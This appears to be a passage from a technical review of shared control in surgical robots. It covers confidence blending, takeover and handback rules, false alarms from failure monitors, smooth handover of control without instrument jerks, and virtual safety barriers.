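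### Later tests on stitching

The STAR team later applied the idea to stitching synthetic vaginal tissue. The robot sewed by itself when its confidence was high and otherwise prompted the operator to adjust the position of a stitch. Fully autonomous sewing placed 85.4% of stitches accurately, and this rose to 98.1% with about 25% human intervention.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, used confidence to share control continuously. The surgeon steers a da Vinci research robot, and software predicts where the surgeon's hand is heading. The robot also has its own target, such as the next place to insert the needle. The instrument's actual target is a weighted average:

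target = λ × robot's target + (1 − λ) × surgeon's predicted target

The symbol λ (lambda) stands for the robot's confidence, from 0 to 1. If the robot aims for a point 10 mm along the wound, the surgeon aims for a point at 5 mm, and λ is 0.8, the instrument heads for 9 mm. At λ = 0, the robot follows the surgeon.

Confidence depends on how often a camera detects either of two tracking markers, one on the instrument and one on the artificial tissue. The software adds to one total, α, whenever it detects at least one marker and to another, β, whenever it detects neither. Confidence is λ = α/(α + β). If both kinds of moment carry equal weight, 80 moments with a marker in view and 20 without give λ = 0.8. Because the totals include past moments, confidence declines gradually when the camera loses the markers. Engineers can speed up the decline by giving more weight to moments without a marker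 in view.

This λ measures whether the robot can see but not whether it has the right target, so a robot with a clear view and the wrong insertion point would still steer the surgeon's needle to the wrong place.

The software also has to recognise which part of a stitch the surgeon is making, because the robot helps with different directions of movement in each part. For example, while the surgeon pushes the needle through, the robot limits only sideways movement along the wound. Recognition was about 81% accurate in validation but only 65% to 67% when other people used the system, so the robot could be applying the wrong kind of help, or none, about a third of the time.

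Despite this, the system helped. Seven novices, a medical student and a neurosurgeon, none of whom had used a surgical robot, each sewed four stitches in silicone with and without assistance. The novices' average time fell from 892 to 653 seconds, and the neurosurgeon's from 1,162 to 874. The novices' average error in needle angle fell from 29 to 7 degrees, probably in part because a pedal made the robot turn the needle to the correct angle automatically. The benefit might be smaller at a normal console, because participants worked from a flat screen with an added 50-millisecond delay. This setup was meant to emphasise how much more the robot could sense.

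The main argument for sharing control continuously is that the surgeon stays involved and control never shifts suddenly. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026), a paper on tiny robots moved by magnets, notes that an earlier system that switched fully between human and machine saved time but made abrupt transitions.

Continuous sharing can combine two good plans into a bad one. If the surgeon steers to the left of a blood vessel and the robot steers to the right, an equal blend of their commands sends the instrument into the vessel. Continuous sharing therefore suits steps where both have the same target and the robot only refines the movement. Where their plans might conflict, it is safer for one of them to have control.

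### When a takeover is worth its cost

Taking over interrupts the work and demands the surgeon's attention, so a small problem may not justify it. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) derived a condition for when taking over is justified. Their result comes from general robotics, not surgery. It assumes that the human and robot share one goal, that only one of them has control at a time, and that everything that matters can be expressed as a quantity to minimize.

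Suppose the robot has control. The condition for the human to take over is

D ≥ H/p

Here D is the human's cost advantage, or how much higher the expected future cost would be if the robot kept control. H is the cost of taking over, including the mental effort and the risk of the transition. The override probability, p, is the chance that the human intervenes when the robot hasn't asked for help. The original theorem uses matrices for D and H because the costs depend on the state of the machine, but single numbers are enough to show how it works.

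In the model, an attempted takeover incurs a loss of H whether or not it succeeds, but it avoids a loss of D only with probability p. The average loss avoided is therefore p × D, and the attempt is worthwhile if this is at least H. Dividing by p gives the condition D ≥ H/p.

If H is 2, the human's advantage must be at least 4 when p is 0.5, but only 2.5 when p is 0.8. Banik and Hovakimyan interpret a high p as an attentive human, who therefore takes over at a smaller cost advantage. With an advantage of 3, for example, the attentive human saves an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than the cost of 2, while the less attentive human saves only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

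The robot can also request a takeover, which carries a penalty A and raises the chance of a transfer from p to 1 if the human agrees. The request is worth adding when (1 − p) × D is greater than A, so a less attentive human, with a lower p, makes it worthwhile at a smaller advantage D. If A is also 2 and p is 0.8, the human should act alone when D is between 2.5 and 10, and the robot should also ask when D is above 10. At p = 0.5, both limits are 4, so the robot should ask whenever a takeover is worthwhile.

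Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a simulated human whose probability of overriding changed during the flight. Their rule had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone's error exceeded a fixed limit, had the highest cost, 55.3. Bad timing seems a better explanation for this than the unnecessary transitions Banik and Hovakimyan suggested, because the simpler rule switched control 0.92 times per flight on average, compared with 1.8 for their own rule.

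The formula would be hard to use directly in an operating room because D would have to measure a torn artery and a minute's delay in the same units, and nobody has a convincing way to do that. Taken literally, it also implies that an inattentive surgeon should tolerate more trouble before acting, which a patient is unlikely to want. The formula is more useful to designers. Halving the cost of a takeover from 2 to 1 lowers the threshold at p = 0.5 from 4 to 2, a bigger improvement than raising p to 0.8. Making it easier to take over may therefore help more than urging surgeons to pay attention.

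### Why handback needs a stricter test

The theorem has a different condition for returning control to the robot, which must be better than the human by at least H + A, and both sides must agree. With the numbers above, an attentive human takes over when the human's advantage reaches 2.5 but hands back only when the robot's advantage reaches 4. Between these points, whoever has control keeps it. Thermostats have a similar gap between the temperatures at which the heating comes on and goes off, so that it doesn't switch constantly.

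*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested separate thresholds for takeover and handback with a human operator and a pair of physical robot arms. The tasks, folding towels and packing boxes, were not surgical. The system calculates two scores. One measures how closely the camera images match those from successful runs. The other measures how closely the robot's planned movement matches what the arms did at similar points in those runs.

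Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using successful expert runs that they had kept out of the training data. The operator gets control if, on two checks in a row, either score falls among the worst 5% of scores from those runs. The robot gets control back only if both scores are better than the worst 30% on two checks in a row. While the operator works, the software keeps planning movements without making them, so the system can tell whether the robot is ready.

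The team compared AutoIntervene with other methods on a task in which the robot opened a box lid. In ten runs they moved the box 5 cm so that the robot's grasp failed, and in ten they left it alone. AutoIntervene gave the operator control after every failed grasp, returned it correctly every time and never interrupted a normal run.

An earlier method, RND-DAgger, scores how unfamiliar the scene is and gives control to the operator when the score is above a threshold and to the robot when it is below. It caught 80% of the failures, but only 16% of its takeovers were justified, and it interrupted nine of the ten normal runs. Because the same threshold applied in both directions, a small rise in the score after a handback could immediately return control to the operator. Requiring the score to stay below the threshold for longer before a handback only postponed the problem, and just 12% of the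 resulting handbacks were valid.

Checking the camera images alone was not enough for a safe handback. When Tang and Zhi removed the movement score, 90% of the takeovers still happened, but only 56% of the handbacks were valid. The scene could look normal again before the robot had a sensible plan. A surgeon could face the same problem after a bleed, when the view is clear but the robot still plans to sew where the tissue used to be.

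Ten runs of each kind is a small test. A system that interrupted one normal run in four would still complete ten normal runs without a false alarm about 6% of the time. AutoIntervene's handback is also too quick for surgery. The system checks the scores 30 times per second while the operator has control, so two good results take less than a tenth of a second, which is far too short to know that bleeding has stopped. In surgery, good scores should let the robot offer to take back control, and the surgeon should decide whether to accept.

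Operators tend to keep control longer than they need to. Over two rounds of training on seven tasks, they had control for an average of 180 seconds per task when they chose when to switch, and 123 seconds when AutoIntervene did. In surgery, though, a minute of unnecessary manual work is usually a much smaller problem than returning control to the robot too early.

### Why most alarms may be false

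Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a monitor checks the robot at 1,000 moments in an operation, and the robot is failing at two of them. The monitor detects 95% of failures and gives a false alarm at 1% of normal moments. On average, it detects about two failures (0.95 × 2 = 1.9) and gives about ten false alarms (0.01 × 998 = 9.98), so only about one alarm in six is real. If each moment lasts a second, the surgeon gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

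Huang and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate of 2.5% per run, which is much better than the 1% at each moment in this example. But an operation contains many runs. If each of the 17 tasks in the gallbladder experiment had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about one operation in three would have at least one.

A surgeon also has less reason to trust an alarm when the robot rarely fails. In Huang and colleagues' needle task, the robot failed in half of its ordinary attempts. At that rate, given their overall detection figures, about 97% of alarms would be real. If the robot improved until it failed once in 100 attempts, the same monitor would give about ten true alarms and 25 false ones in 1,000 attempts, so fewer than a third of alarms would be real.

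A surgeon who has checked ten alarms and found nothing wrong has good reason to take the next one less seriously, even though it may be real. If every alarm forces a takeover, the false ones also interrupt the operation, and the surgeon may want to switch the monitor off.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Waiting for two alarms in a row, as AutoIntervene does, works well if false alarms are brief and random. If successive checks were independent, it would cut false alarms in the example above from ten to about 0.1 and still detect about 90% of failures. But blood can stay on the lens for many checks and cause a false alarm on every one, and waiting for a second alarm also delays the response to a real failure.

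It may help more to base the robot's response to an alarm on the surgical step. Before the robot cuts a duct, an alarm should stop it until the surgeon has looked. While the robot is only moving the camera, the same alarm could pause the movement and show a message without making the surgeon take over.

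## Switching control without jerking the instrument

When a surgeon takes over from a robot, the instrument should stay where it is until the surgeon moves it. This takes some engineering on a teleoperated robot. In the opening example, the instrument travels several centimetres along the cut while the robot sews the bowel, but the hand control at the console stays where the surgeon left it. By the time blood hides the needle, the hand control no longer matches the instrument. This difference in position and orientation is called pose mismatch.

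### Why the instrument would jump

A common way to link a hand control to an instrument is to program the motors to act as if a spring and a damper joined the two. The spring pulls them towards matching positions, and the damper resists differences in speed so they don't bounce. The link works in both directions, so the surgeon feels some of the resistance the instrument meets.

Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, start from this link. If d is the position of the hand control minus that of the instrument, and v is the difference in their speeds, the forces are

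force on hand control = −K × d − B × v

force on instrument = K × d + B × v

K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the strength of the damper. The original equations use matrices to cover every direction of movement, but one direction is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre (N/m) and the surgeon switches to teleoperation with a mismatch of 5 cm. Nothing is moving yet, so v is zero and the force is 200 × 0.05 = 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The force acts on both ends at once, so the surgeon feels a sudden tug and the instrument lurches towards the position that matches the hand. If the surgeon grips the hand control firmly, the spring pulls the instrument towards a position 5 cm away, although nobody has commanded any movement.

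A softer spring would reduce the jerk but make the instrument harder to use. At 50 N/m, the same mismatch gives only 2.5 N. But the spring also carries the surgeon's push to the tissue, so to press with 2 N, the surgeon would have to hold the hand control 4 cm ahead of the instrument, compared with 1 cm for the stiffer spring.

### Waiting for alignment or keeping the offset

The simplest remedy is to have motors move the hand control to the position that matches the instrument before teleoperation starts. The surgeon has to wait, which may be unacceptable if they are taking over because a vessel is bleeding. Ferraguti and colleagues also point out that a hurried surgeon might grab the hand control before it has finished moving. The controller that aligns it keeps increasing the force until the hand control is aligned, so holding the hand control back can make the controller unstable and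 prolong the wait.

Another remedy is to keep the mismatch constant. The software records the offset L at the moment of the switch and replaces d with d − L in both equations. This is equivalent to giving the spring a natural length of L, so it exerts no force at first and the surgeon can start immediately. If the offset is 5 cm, the hand control stays 5 cm away from the position that would match the instrument.

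Ferraguti and colleagues object that the surgeon must then constantly compensate mentally for the offset, in an emergency that already demands full attention. They add that the forces the surgeon feels are misleading when the poses don't match. They measured neither effect, and the first may be small for a surgeon who watches the instrument on a screen and can't see the hand control next to it.

Constant offsets are also still in use. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) connects a small commercial hand control to the research version of the da Vinci. The software stores the starting positions of the stylus and the instrument and sends only the changes, scaled to about a quarter, so 4 cm of hand movement moves the instrument about 1 cm. If the hand runs out of room, the operator can press a clutch button and return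 the stylus to the middle of its range without moving the instrument. The software stores new starting positions but keeps the old reference for orientation, so tilting the stylus has the same effect as before.

An operator who uses a clutch like this changes the position offset many times during an operation, so a constant offset is a reasonable choice for an urgent takeover, at least on a robot without force feedback.

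### Shrinking the offset to zero

Ferraguti and colleagues wanted to avoid both the jerk and the permanent offset. Their solution starts with the spring at its natural length, as above, and then gradually shortens that length to zero. The hand control is drawn into the matching position, but the instrument feels nothing until the two are nearly aligned. The new equations are

force on hand control = −K × (d − l(t)) − B × v

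force on instrument = α(t) × [K × (d − l(t)) + B × v]

The function l(t) is the spring's natural length at time t. It begins at L, so the initial force is zero, and falls smoothly to zero over a period the designer chooses. In the earlier example, suppose l(t) has fallen from 5 cm to 4 cm and the surgeon's hand hasn't moved. The spring is now stretched by 1 cm and pulls the hand towards alignment with 200 × 0.01 = 2 N. The pull stays gentle if the hand follows. If the surgeon holds still, the pull grows gradually to 10 N as l(t) falls to zero, but it acts only on the hand.

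The function α(t), between 0 and 1, is the share of the spring and damper force that reaches the instrument. It is the product of two factors, one that depends on the remaining mismatch d and one that depends on the remaining natural length l(t). In the experiment described below, each factor was 0 when its distance was above 10 mm and 1 when it was below 5 mm, with a smooth curve in between. If both distances are 7.5 mm, each factor is one half and the instrument receives a quarter of the force.

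Both factors are necessary. If α depended only on l(t), a surgeon who held the hand control still would eventually send the full 10 N to the instrument. If it depended only on d, a surgeon who moved quickly to the matching position would bring d to zero while l(t) was still 4 cm, and the compressed spring would push the instrument away with 8 N.

Once α reaches 1, it stays there, even if the hand control and instrument later move apart. Otherwise, normal work could break the connection. With a spring stiffness of 50 N/m, pressing on tissue with 0.5 N opens a 10 mm gap, which would be enough to bring α back to zero.

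The designer can adjust how soon the surgeon gains control. In *Interaction Control for Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a doctoral thesis on the same project, Ferraguti (2015) explains that larger thresholds connect the instrument sooner but leave the surgeon to deal with forces remaining from the end of the alignment. Between the thresholds, the surgeon has partial control, which decreases as the mismatch grows.

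With this remedy, the surgeon still has to wait, because they can't move the instrument while α is zero. Ferraguti and colleagues expect the wait to be shorter than with automatic alignment, since the surgeon's hand and the motors work together. But a constant offset would be faster for a surgeon who needs to reach a bleeding vessel immediately.

### How energy tanks keep the link stable

A real spring and damper can't create energy. The spring gives back at most what someone put into it, and the damper turns motion into heat. Engineers call a system with this property passive. Passivity is useful in surgery because a passive robot remains stable when it touches any other passive object, even if nobody knows exactly how stiff the object is.

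The new equations lose this property for two reasons. Changing the natural length of a loaded spring can add energy. With the factor α, the forces on the two ends are also no longer equal and opposite, so energy can enter at one end without leaving at the other. The extra energy could feed an oscillation that grows until the instrument shakes.

An energy tank prevents this by tracking how much energy the link can use. The tank is a number in the software, measured in joules, and the hand control and the instrument each have one. When damping removes energy from an arm, the software adds that amount to the arm's tank. When the link pushes an arm in the direction it is already moving, the software subtracts the energy this takes. For example, a force of 2 N acting over 5 cm takes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 joules. If the arm moves against the force, the tank gains energy instead. The link can therefore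 use only the energy that the tanks held at the start and any added since.

In the experiment, each tank could hold up to 20 joules. If one fell below 5 joules, it could receive energy from the other, provided the other had at least 10. A full tank passed on any further energy it collected. The upper limit matters because a very large reserve would let the robot behave unstably for a long time before the energy ran out.

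When the tank falls to 1 joule, the software stops the link from drawing on it and sets the link's force to zero. This preserves stability, but the surgeon can no longer steer the instrument. Before that happens, the software can add damping to refill the tank, which makes the hand control feel heavier. Ferraguti and colleagues left for later work the question of how to reduce the force gradually as a tank runs low.

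Although the tanks keep the system stable, they give limited protection against a single hard push. Twenty joules would lift a one-kilogram weight about two metres, while a 50 N/m spring stretched by 8 cm holds only 0.16 joules, so an almost full tank could easily supply the energy for a damaging jerk. The gradual change in l(t) and α(t) prevents the first jerk, and the tanks prevent energy from building up afterwards. Neither detects whether the surgeon is steering towards the right organ, and Ferraguti and colleagues say a complete system would need other safety measures to monitor the task.

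### The needle experiment

The team tested the method with a robot from I-SUR, a European project on automating simple surgical tasks. The robot pushed a needle into an artificial abdomen with model organs under a layer of gelatin. The researchers pretended that the needle had missed its target, and the system switched to teleoperation so that an operator could pull the needle out and insert it again by hand.

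When control switched, the hand control was out of position by 6 mm, 18.7 mm and 77.4 mm along the three axes, or about 8 cm in a straight line. The spring's stiffness was 50 N/m, so connecting it without correction would have produced a sudden force of about 4 N.

With the correction, the operator felt a force that guided the hand into position. The needle stayed still until the hand control was within 10 mm of the matching position, then moved with the control. The researchers recorded no spikes, oscillations or abrupt movements. Their close-up plot of the alignment ends 2.2 seconds after the switch, which suggests the operator waited no longer than that. Both tanks stayed well above their lower limits, and the robot never needed extra damping.

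The measurements come from a single switch, and the team didn't test the other remedies. The hand control had no motors to turn the operator's wrist, so the researchers kept the needle's orientation fixed during teleoperation. The result therefore supports the method only for differences in position. Differences in orientation would matter more for a curved suturing needle than for a straight one.

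Ferraguti's thesis describes a later version of the robot that used two arms to suture a practice pad. The surgeon had a hand control for each arm and could switch to teleoperation at any moment with an on-screen button. The tests of this version mainly checked whether the same software could run a different task, and they did not repeat the measurements of the switch in control.

### Moving the hand control with the robot

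Moving the hand control whenever the instrument moves can prevent a mismatch. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a two-armed robot for general handling tasks that does this. When the robot takes over one arm, the software stops sending the operator's commands to that arm and checks that the switch has happened. The arm and its hand control then make the planned movement together, while the operator continues to steer the other arm. The moving hand control also lets the operator feel that the robot is working.

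In surgery, this approach would let the surgeon take over immediately and without an offset, provided their hand is already on the control. A surgeon who has let go would have to catch a moving handle or stop it first.

### A guiding tube around the planned path

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center combined a moving hand control with a way to gradually change the robot's share of control. *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures* (Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that covers autonomy levels 0, 1 and 2 with the same controls. The surgeon chooses the level, and the software adjusts the controls to suit it and the current part of the task.

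The method surrounds the instrument's planned path with a virtual tube. Inside the tube, the surgeon can move the instrument freely. If the instrument reaches the wall, a virtual spring pushes it back, and the surgeon feels this force through the hand control. Narrowing the tube keeps the instrument closer to the path and leaves less of the steering to the surgeon. The robot can also apply a forward force that drives the instrument along the path without the surgeon's input.

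| Setting | Level 0: surgeon moves freely | Level 1: tube guides the surgeon | Level 2: robot moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward force along the path | 0 | 0 | Above 0 (2 N in the tests) |
| Force that changes the tube's width | 0 | Acts until the tube has the chosen radius | 0 |
| Tube radius | Adjusts to the instrument | Set by the chosen amount of support | 0 |
| Freedom to rotate | Adjusts to the instrument | Set by the chosen amount of support | 0 |
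| Slack along the path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At level 0 the software keeps the tube but resizes it so that the instrument is always inside, and the surgeon never feels a wall. The software also tracks the nearest part of the path, so it can start guiding from there if the surgeon asks for help.

At level 1 the surgeon provides all the forward movement, and the radius determines how much the robot helps. The software sets the radius by multiplying a maximum radius by a number between 0 and 1. If the maximum is 100 mm and the number is 0.05, the radius is 5 mm. The team tested radii from 1 mm to 10 mm. When the surgeon chooses a new radius, the wall moves there gradually, as if it had weight and friction.

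At level 2 the tube closes completely, and the virtual spring ties the instrument to a point on the path. The forward force pushes this point along, while damping limits its speed. The surgeon can still intervene by pushing or pulling on the hand control, because the software adds the part of that force along the path to the forward force. If the robot pushes forward with 2 N and the surgeon pulls back with 1.5 N, 0.5 N remains, and the point settles at a quarter of its unhindered speed. Pulling back with 2 N would stop it. In a simulation, a virtual barrier stopped the instrument in the same way.

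This gives the surgeon an option between letting the robot continue and taking over completely. A surgeon who is unsure about a stitch can briefly slow the robot down to look. The guiding forces act through the hand control, and the instrument follows it, so the hand control and instrument are already aligned if the surgeon then switches to level 1.

The method also deals with handing control back to the robot. After the surgeon has worked by hand, the instrument is probably some distance from the robot's planned path, and returning it there immediately would jerk it. Instead, the wall of the guiding tube gradually closes in and draws the instrument towards the path as the forward movement builds up. The surgeon has to confirm every change of autonomy level, in either direction.

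Hagmann and colleagues demonstrated the method on a real surgical robot with two training tasks. In one, the peg transfer, the robot approached and picked up a ring at level 2. The user then switched to level 1 and moved the ring along the path, where the tube radius varied, before placing it on another peg. The user opened and closed the gripper throughout. A camera system tracked the training pad to give the software the pegs' positions.

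In the suturing task, the robot and the user placed a row of stitches in a training pad. The robot moved a special stitching device from one stitch to the next, and the user closed the device to make each stitch. The robot stayed at level 2 throughout, so the demonstration shows that the tube can guide a useful task but provides no evidence about changing levels.

Both tasks succeeded and the recorded movements were smooth, but the team did not report how the method compared with ordinary teleoperation. An expert also had to design each path and sequence of steps by hand. That is practical for a training pad, but bowel shifts during an operation, and a bleed can make the planned path useless. A surgeon who takes over then needs level 0, because even gentle guidance could pull the instrument the wrong way.

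No clinicians had tested the method when the paper came out, and the team listed a study with them as future work. A related study followed, but its participants were students who were new to the system. In *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, Papenmeier, Hagmann and colleagues asked them to supervise a robot doing a ring transfer. In one condition the students only watched, and in the other they also held the hand control and felt it move. The robot failed in some trials, and the students had to take over.

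When participants held the hand control, they noticed failures sooner, trusted the system more and felt more in control. They didn't finish the task faster or more accurately, and they reported more physical effort. That effort might be acceptable for a few stitches but tiring over an hour. There appears to be no later published test of the guiding tube with surgeons.

### Reconnecting the instrument in a live pig

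The best recent measurements of reconnection come from a console with no autonomous functions. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes a console with hand controls built from two ordinary robot arms. The hardware cost about $5,500, and the team used the console in removing a pig's gallbladder. A veterinarian practised for 18 minutes in a simulator, then operated through the console for 32.5 minutes, mainly to handle the gallbladder and separate it from the surrounding tissue. The team completed the other steps by conventional means.

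The operator used a foot pedal as a clutch. While the pedal was pressed, the instrument copied the hand's movements at one third of their size. Releasing it let the operator move the hand control to a more comfortable position while the instrument stayed in place. When the operator pressed the pedal again, the hand control and instrument reconnected in positions that no longer matched, as also happens in a takeover.

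The console uses a constant offset. When the pedal goes down, the software stores the current positions of both, and from then on

instrument's target = instrument's stored position + ⅓ × (hand's movement since the pedal went down)

At the moment of reconnection the hand hasn't yet moved, so the target is simply the instrument's current position.

The console responded within 0.2 seconds to all 101 pedal presses and releases. The team analysed 46 cases in which the right hand disconnected, moved and reconnected. The hand typically moved 56.5 mm while disconnected, and the instrument moved 0.10 mm. On reconnection, the target typically jumped by 11 micrometres, less than the width of a human hair.

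The tiny jump shows that the software worked as intended, but it is a jump in the target's position, not the instrument's. In bench tests, the instrument moved between 1.11 and 3.34 mm immediately after reconnection because the operator's hand was already moving when the pedal went down. At one-third scale, 3.34 mm corresponds to about 1 cm of hand movement. A surgeon hurrying to take over could easily press the pedal while moving their hand too. One precaution would be to connect only once the hand is nearly still, although that would add a delay.

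The instrument also moved noticeably during four of the 46 disconnections, by 2.6 to 17.8 mm. The robot did not actively hold a disconnected instrument against outside forces, and the software used wherever it ended up as the new starting position. Reconnection was smooth, but the instrument was no longer where the operator had left it. In a takeover near a blood vessel, a 17.8 mm shift would be a serious error even without a jerk. The robot therefore needs to hold the instrument in place until the surgeon has control.

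Even after a smooth start, the instrument responds with a delay. The instruments lagged about 230 milliseconds behind their targets, mostly because of the controller on the patient's side. At 20 mm per second, an instrument would be about 4.6 mm behind its target. The surgeon's reaction time adds to this delay.

A stored position doesn't solve the problem of the console's grip, because how far the operator's fingers are open directly sets how far the instrument's jaws open. If a surgeon took over with an open hand while a robot was holding a needle, the jaws would open and drop it. A console for sliding autonomy could keep the jaws as they are until the surgeon's grip matches them. Hagmann and colleagues avoided this problem because the user controlled the gripper at every level of autonomy.

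The operation also had one 3.7-minute interruption, during which the measured positions of both instruments were frozen and the team had to restart software on the patient's side. The console kept sending commands throughout, with no gap longer than 20 milliseconds. The pig showed no abnormal signs in the following week, but a surgeon who needed to stop a bleed during the interruption would have had to do it without the robot.

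A shorter stall could cause a different kind of harm by making the instrument jump as soon as the surgeon reconnects. Reconnection is smooth only if the software has the instrument's current position. If the last measurement is several seconds old and the instrument has moved since, the stored position is wrong. The software should therefore check that its measurements are recent before it gives the surgeon control, and alert the surgeon at once if they are not.

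## Safety barriers that stop the surgeon from acting

Even after a smooth takeover, other safety features may stop the surgeon from acting. A virtual barrier can block the path to a bleeding vessel, a sensor at the console can disable the hand controls, and a fault can trigger a lock on an instrument that is holding tissue. These features protect the patient by restricting movement regardless of its purpose.

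### How a virtual barrier works

Before or early in the operation, someone sets up a virtual barrier by marking a region that the instrument must stay out of, such as the tissue around a nerve. If the region comes from a scan, software has to match the scan to the patient, a step called registration, usually by lining up landmarks that appear in both. The software then compares the instrument's position with the forbidden region many times a second.

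Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, describe two ways to enforce the barrier. If the robot's motors can apply a force to the surgeon's hand, the barrier can act like a spring:

resisting force = stiffness × depth beyond the barrier

The surgeon feels a barrier of this kind only after the instrument has gone slightly past it, so the team must leave some room between the barrier and whatever it protects. Other robots measure how hard the surgeon pushes and convert the push into a speed. Their software can set the speed into the region to zero, however hard the surgeon pushes.

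Many barriers also have a slow zone in front of them. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) analysed such a barrier on a robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where surgeon and robot hold the same tool. In the slow zone, the tool's speed towards the barrier falls in proportion to the distance left, which feels to the surgeon like a soft wall that gets firmer. If the zone is 5 mm wide and the surgeon pushes hard enough to move the tool at 10 mm per second outside the zone, the tool advances at only 2 mm per second when it is 1 mm from the barrier, and it stops at the barrier.

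Abbott and Okamura's experiments showed that when a spring barrier exceeds a certain stiffness, the hand control becomes unstable and can start to shake. The stiffness limit depends on how often the software updates the force and on the person holding the control.

### A vessel bleeds 4 mm beyond the barrier

Suppose a surgeon is removing a tumour near a nerve. Before the operation, the team drew a barrier 5 mm in front of the nerve. A small vessel starts to bleed 4 mm past the barrier, 1 mm from the nerve, and the surgeon needs to clamp it. For simplicity, assume that the hand and the instrument move the same distance and that the tissue offers no resistance.

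With a soft barrier of 0.2 newtons per millimetre (N/mm), holding the clamp at the vessel takes 0.2 N/mm × 4 mm = 0.8 N, about the weight of 80 grams. With a stiff barrier of 2 N/mm, it takes 8 N, about the weight of 800 grams, and the surgeon must keep up that force while closing the clamp precisely. If the surgeon's hand relaxes, the barrier pushes the instrument back out, possibly with the vessel in its jaws.

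The soft barrier gets in the surgeon's way less, but it also gives the nerve less protection. An accidental push of 1 N would move the instrument the full 5 mm to the nerve against the soft barrier, but only half a millimetre against the stiff one.

If registration is off by 2 mm, the barrier will be closer to either the surgeon or the nerve than the team intended.

| Where the barrier really is | Force to reach the vessel (soft / stiff) | Force to reach the nerve (soft / stiff) |
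|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 0.8 N / 8 N | 1.0 N / 10 N |
| 2 mm closer to the surgeon | 1.2 N / 12 N | 1.4 N / 14 N |
| 2 mm closer to the nerve | 0.4 N / 4 N | 0.6 N / 6 N |

A barrier placed too shallow makes the vessel harder to reach, and one placed too deep weakens the protection of the nerve. With the stiff barrier, a push of 7 N falls short of the vessel if the barrier is where the team drew it, but goes past the nerve if the barrier is 2 mm too deep. The surgeon can't tell these cases apart by feel, because the barrier feels the same wherever it is. Changing the stiffness doesn't help, because the vessel and the nerve are 1 mm apart and the barrier responds only to the instrument's position. Any barrier that reliably keeps the surgeon off the nerve also makes the vessel hard to reach.

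Registration errors of this kind are common. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that even sophisticated systems often exceed clinically acceptable error, and that robots usually carry out their plans without any independent check of the registration. One automated check failed in more than 6% of cases. In the reviewers' earlier experiment on robotic spine surgery, people who inspected the alignment on a screen could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify the alignment. A surgeon who hits a barrier in an unexpected place may therefore have no good way to tell whether the barrier is misplaced.

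### Why barriers suit bone better than soft tissue

Bone keeps its shape, so when a patient's leg moves during a knee operation, a camera can follow markers attached to the bone, and the barrier moves with them. Engineers at Imperial College London developed barriers for bone surgery with a robot called Acrobot. Soft tissue shifts when the patient breathes and changes shape when the surgeon pulls or cuts it. The gel kidneys in Kilmer and colleagues' experiment changed shape as soon as the suction came on. *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery*, also from Imperial, describes orthopaedics as an unusually rigid environment and argues that soft tissue needs barriers that move during the operation. In 2018, Enayati, Ferrigno and De Momi noted in *Performance metrics for guidance active constraints in surgical robotics* that surgeons already used barriers on bone, but that the difficulty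 of locating and tracking soft tissue had prevented wider use.

Commercial bone-cutting robots enforce their boundaries in different ways. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* (2024) compares the Mako, which pushes back on the surgeon's hand, with the NAVIO, a smaller handheld tool made by Smith & Nephew. When the NAVIO's tip crosses the boundary, its rotating burr slows or stops, so the surgeon can still move the tool without resistance but can't cut.

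The robot needs strong motors to push back, because the surgeon must be able to tell the barrier from the bone. Grinding a pig's skull took 14 to 23 N in one experiment that the 2024 paper cites, and drilling through human thigh bone took 176 to 198 N in another. The stiff barrier in the bleeding example pushes back with 8 N, which would be easy to miss against these forces.

A bone-cutting boundary can still obstruct a surgeon, for example if the implant doesn't fit and the surgeon wants to remove another millimetre of bone outside the plan. How often this happens is unclear, because the studies that the 2024 paper cites measured cutting accuracy, not whether the boundary prevented a necessary cut. The consequences are probably milder than in soft tissue, because the surgeon in an open knee operation can switch to an ordinary saw, whereas in keyhole surgery from a console the robot's instruments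 may be the only ones that can reach the vessel in time.

### Proving that the tool stays behind the barrier

Even a well-placed barrier fails if its software contains a mistake. Testing can't rule out every mistake, so Kouskoulas and colleagues set out to prove that the skull-base robot's tool could never cross its barriers. They wrote a mathematical model of the software and the robot, and used a program that checks every step of a proof. The surgeon defines the safe area with planes, and the tool may go anywhere on the safe side of all of them.

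The robot's original software slowed the tool in every direction near a barrier, even when the surgeon was pulling away. Its designers had therefore written a new rule that reduces only the movement towards the barrier:

new velocity = velocity − (1 − d/D) × (the part of the velocity towards the barrier)

Here d is the distance to the barrier and D is the width of the slow zone. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that this rule is safe for one barrier if the robot reacts instantly. But the real robot can take up to 18.2 milliseconds between decisions. A tool moving at 100 mm per second travels 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a narrow slow zone before the software responded.

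Predicting the tool's movement over the next 18.2 milliseconds solved that problem, but the proof still failed when there was more than one barrier. Where barriers met at a sharp angle, correcting for one could push the tool through another. The designers already knew that their calculation behaved oddly at such angles, but not whether this mattered in practice.

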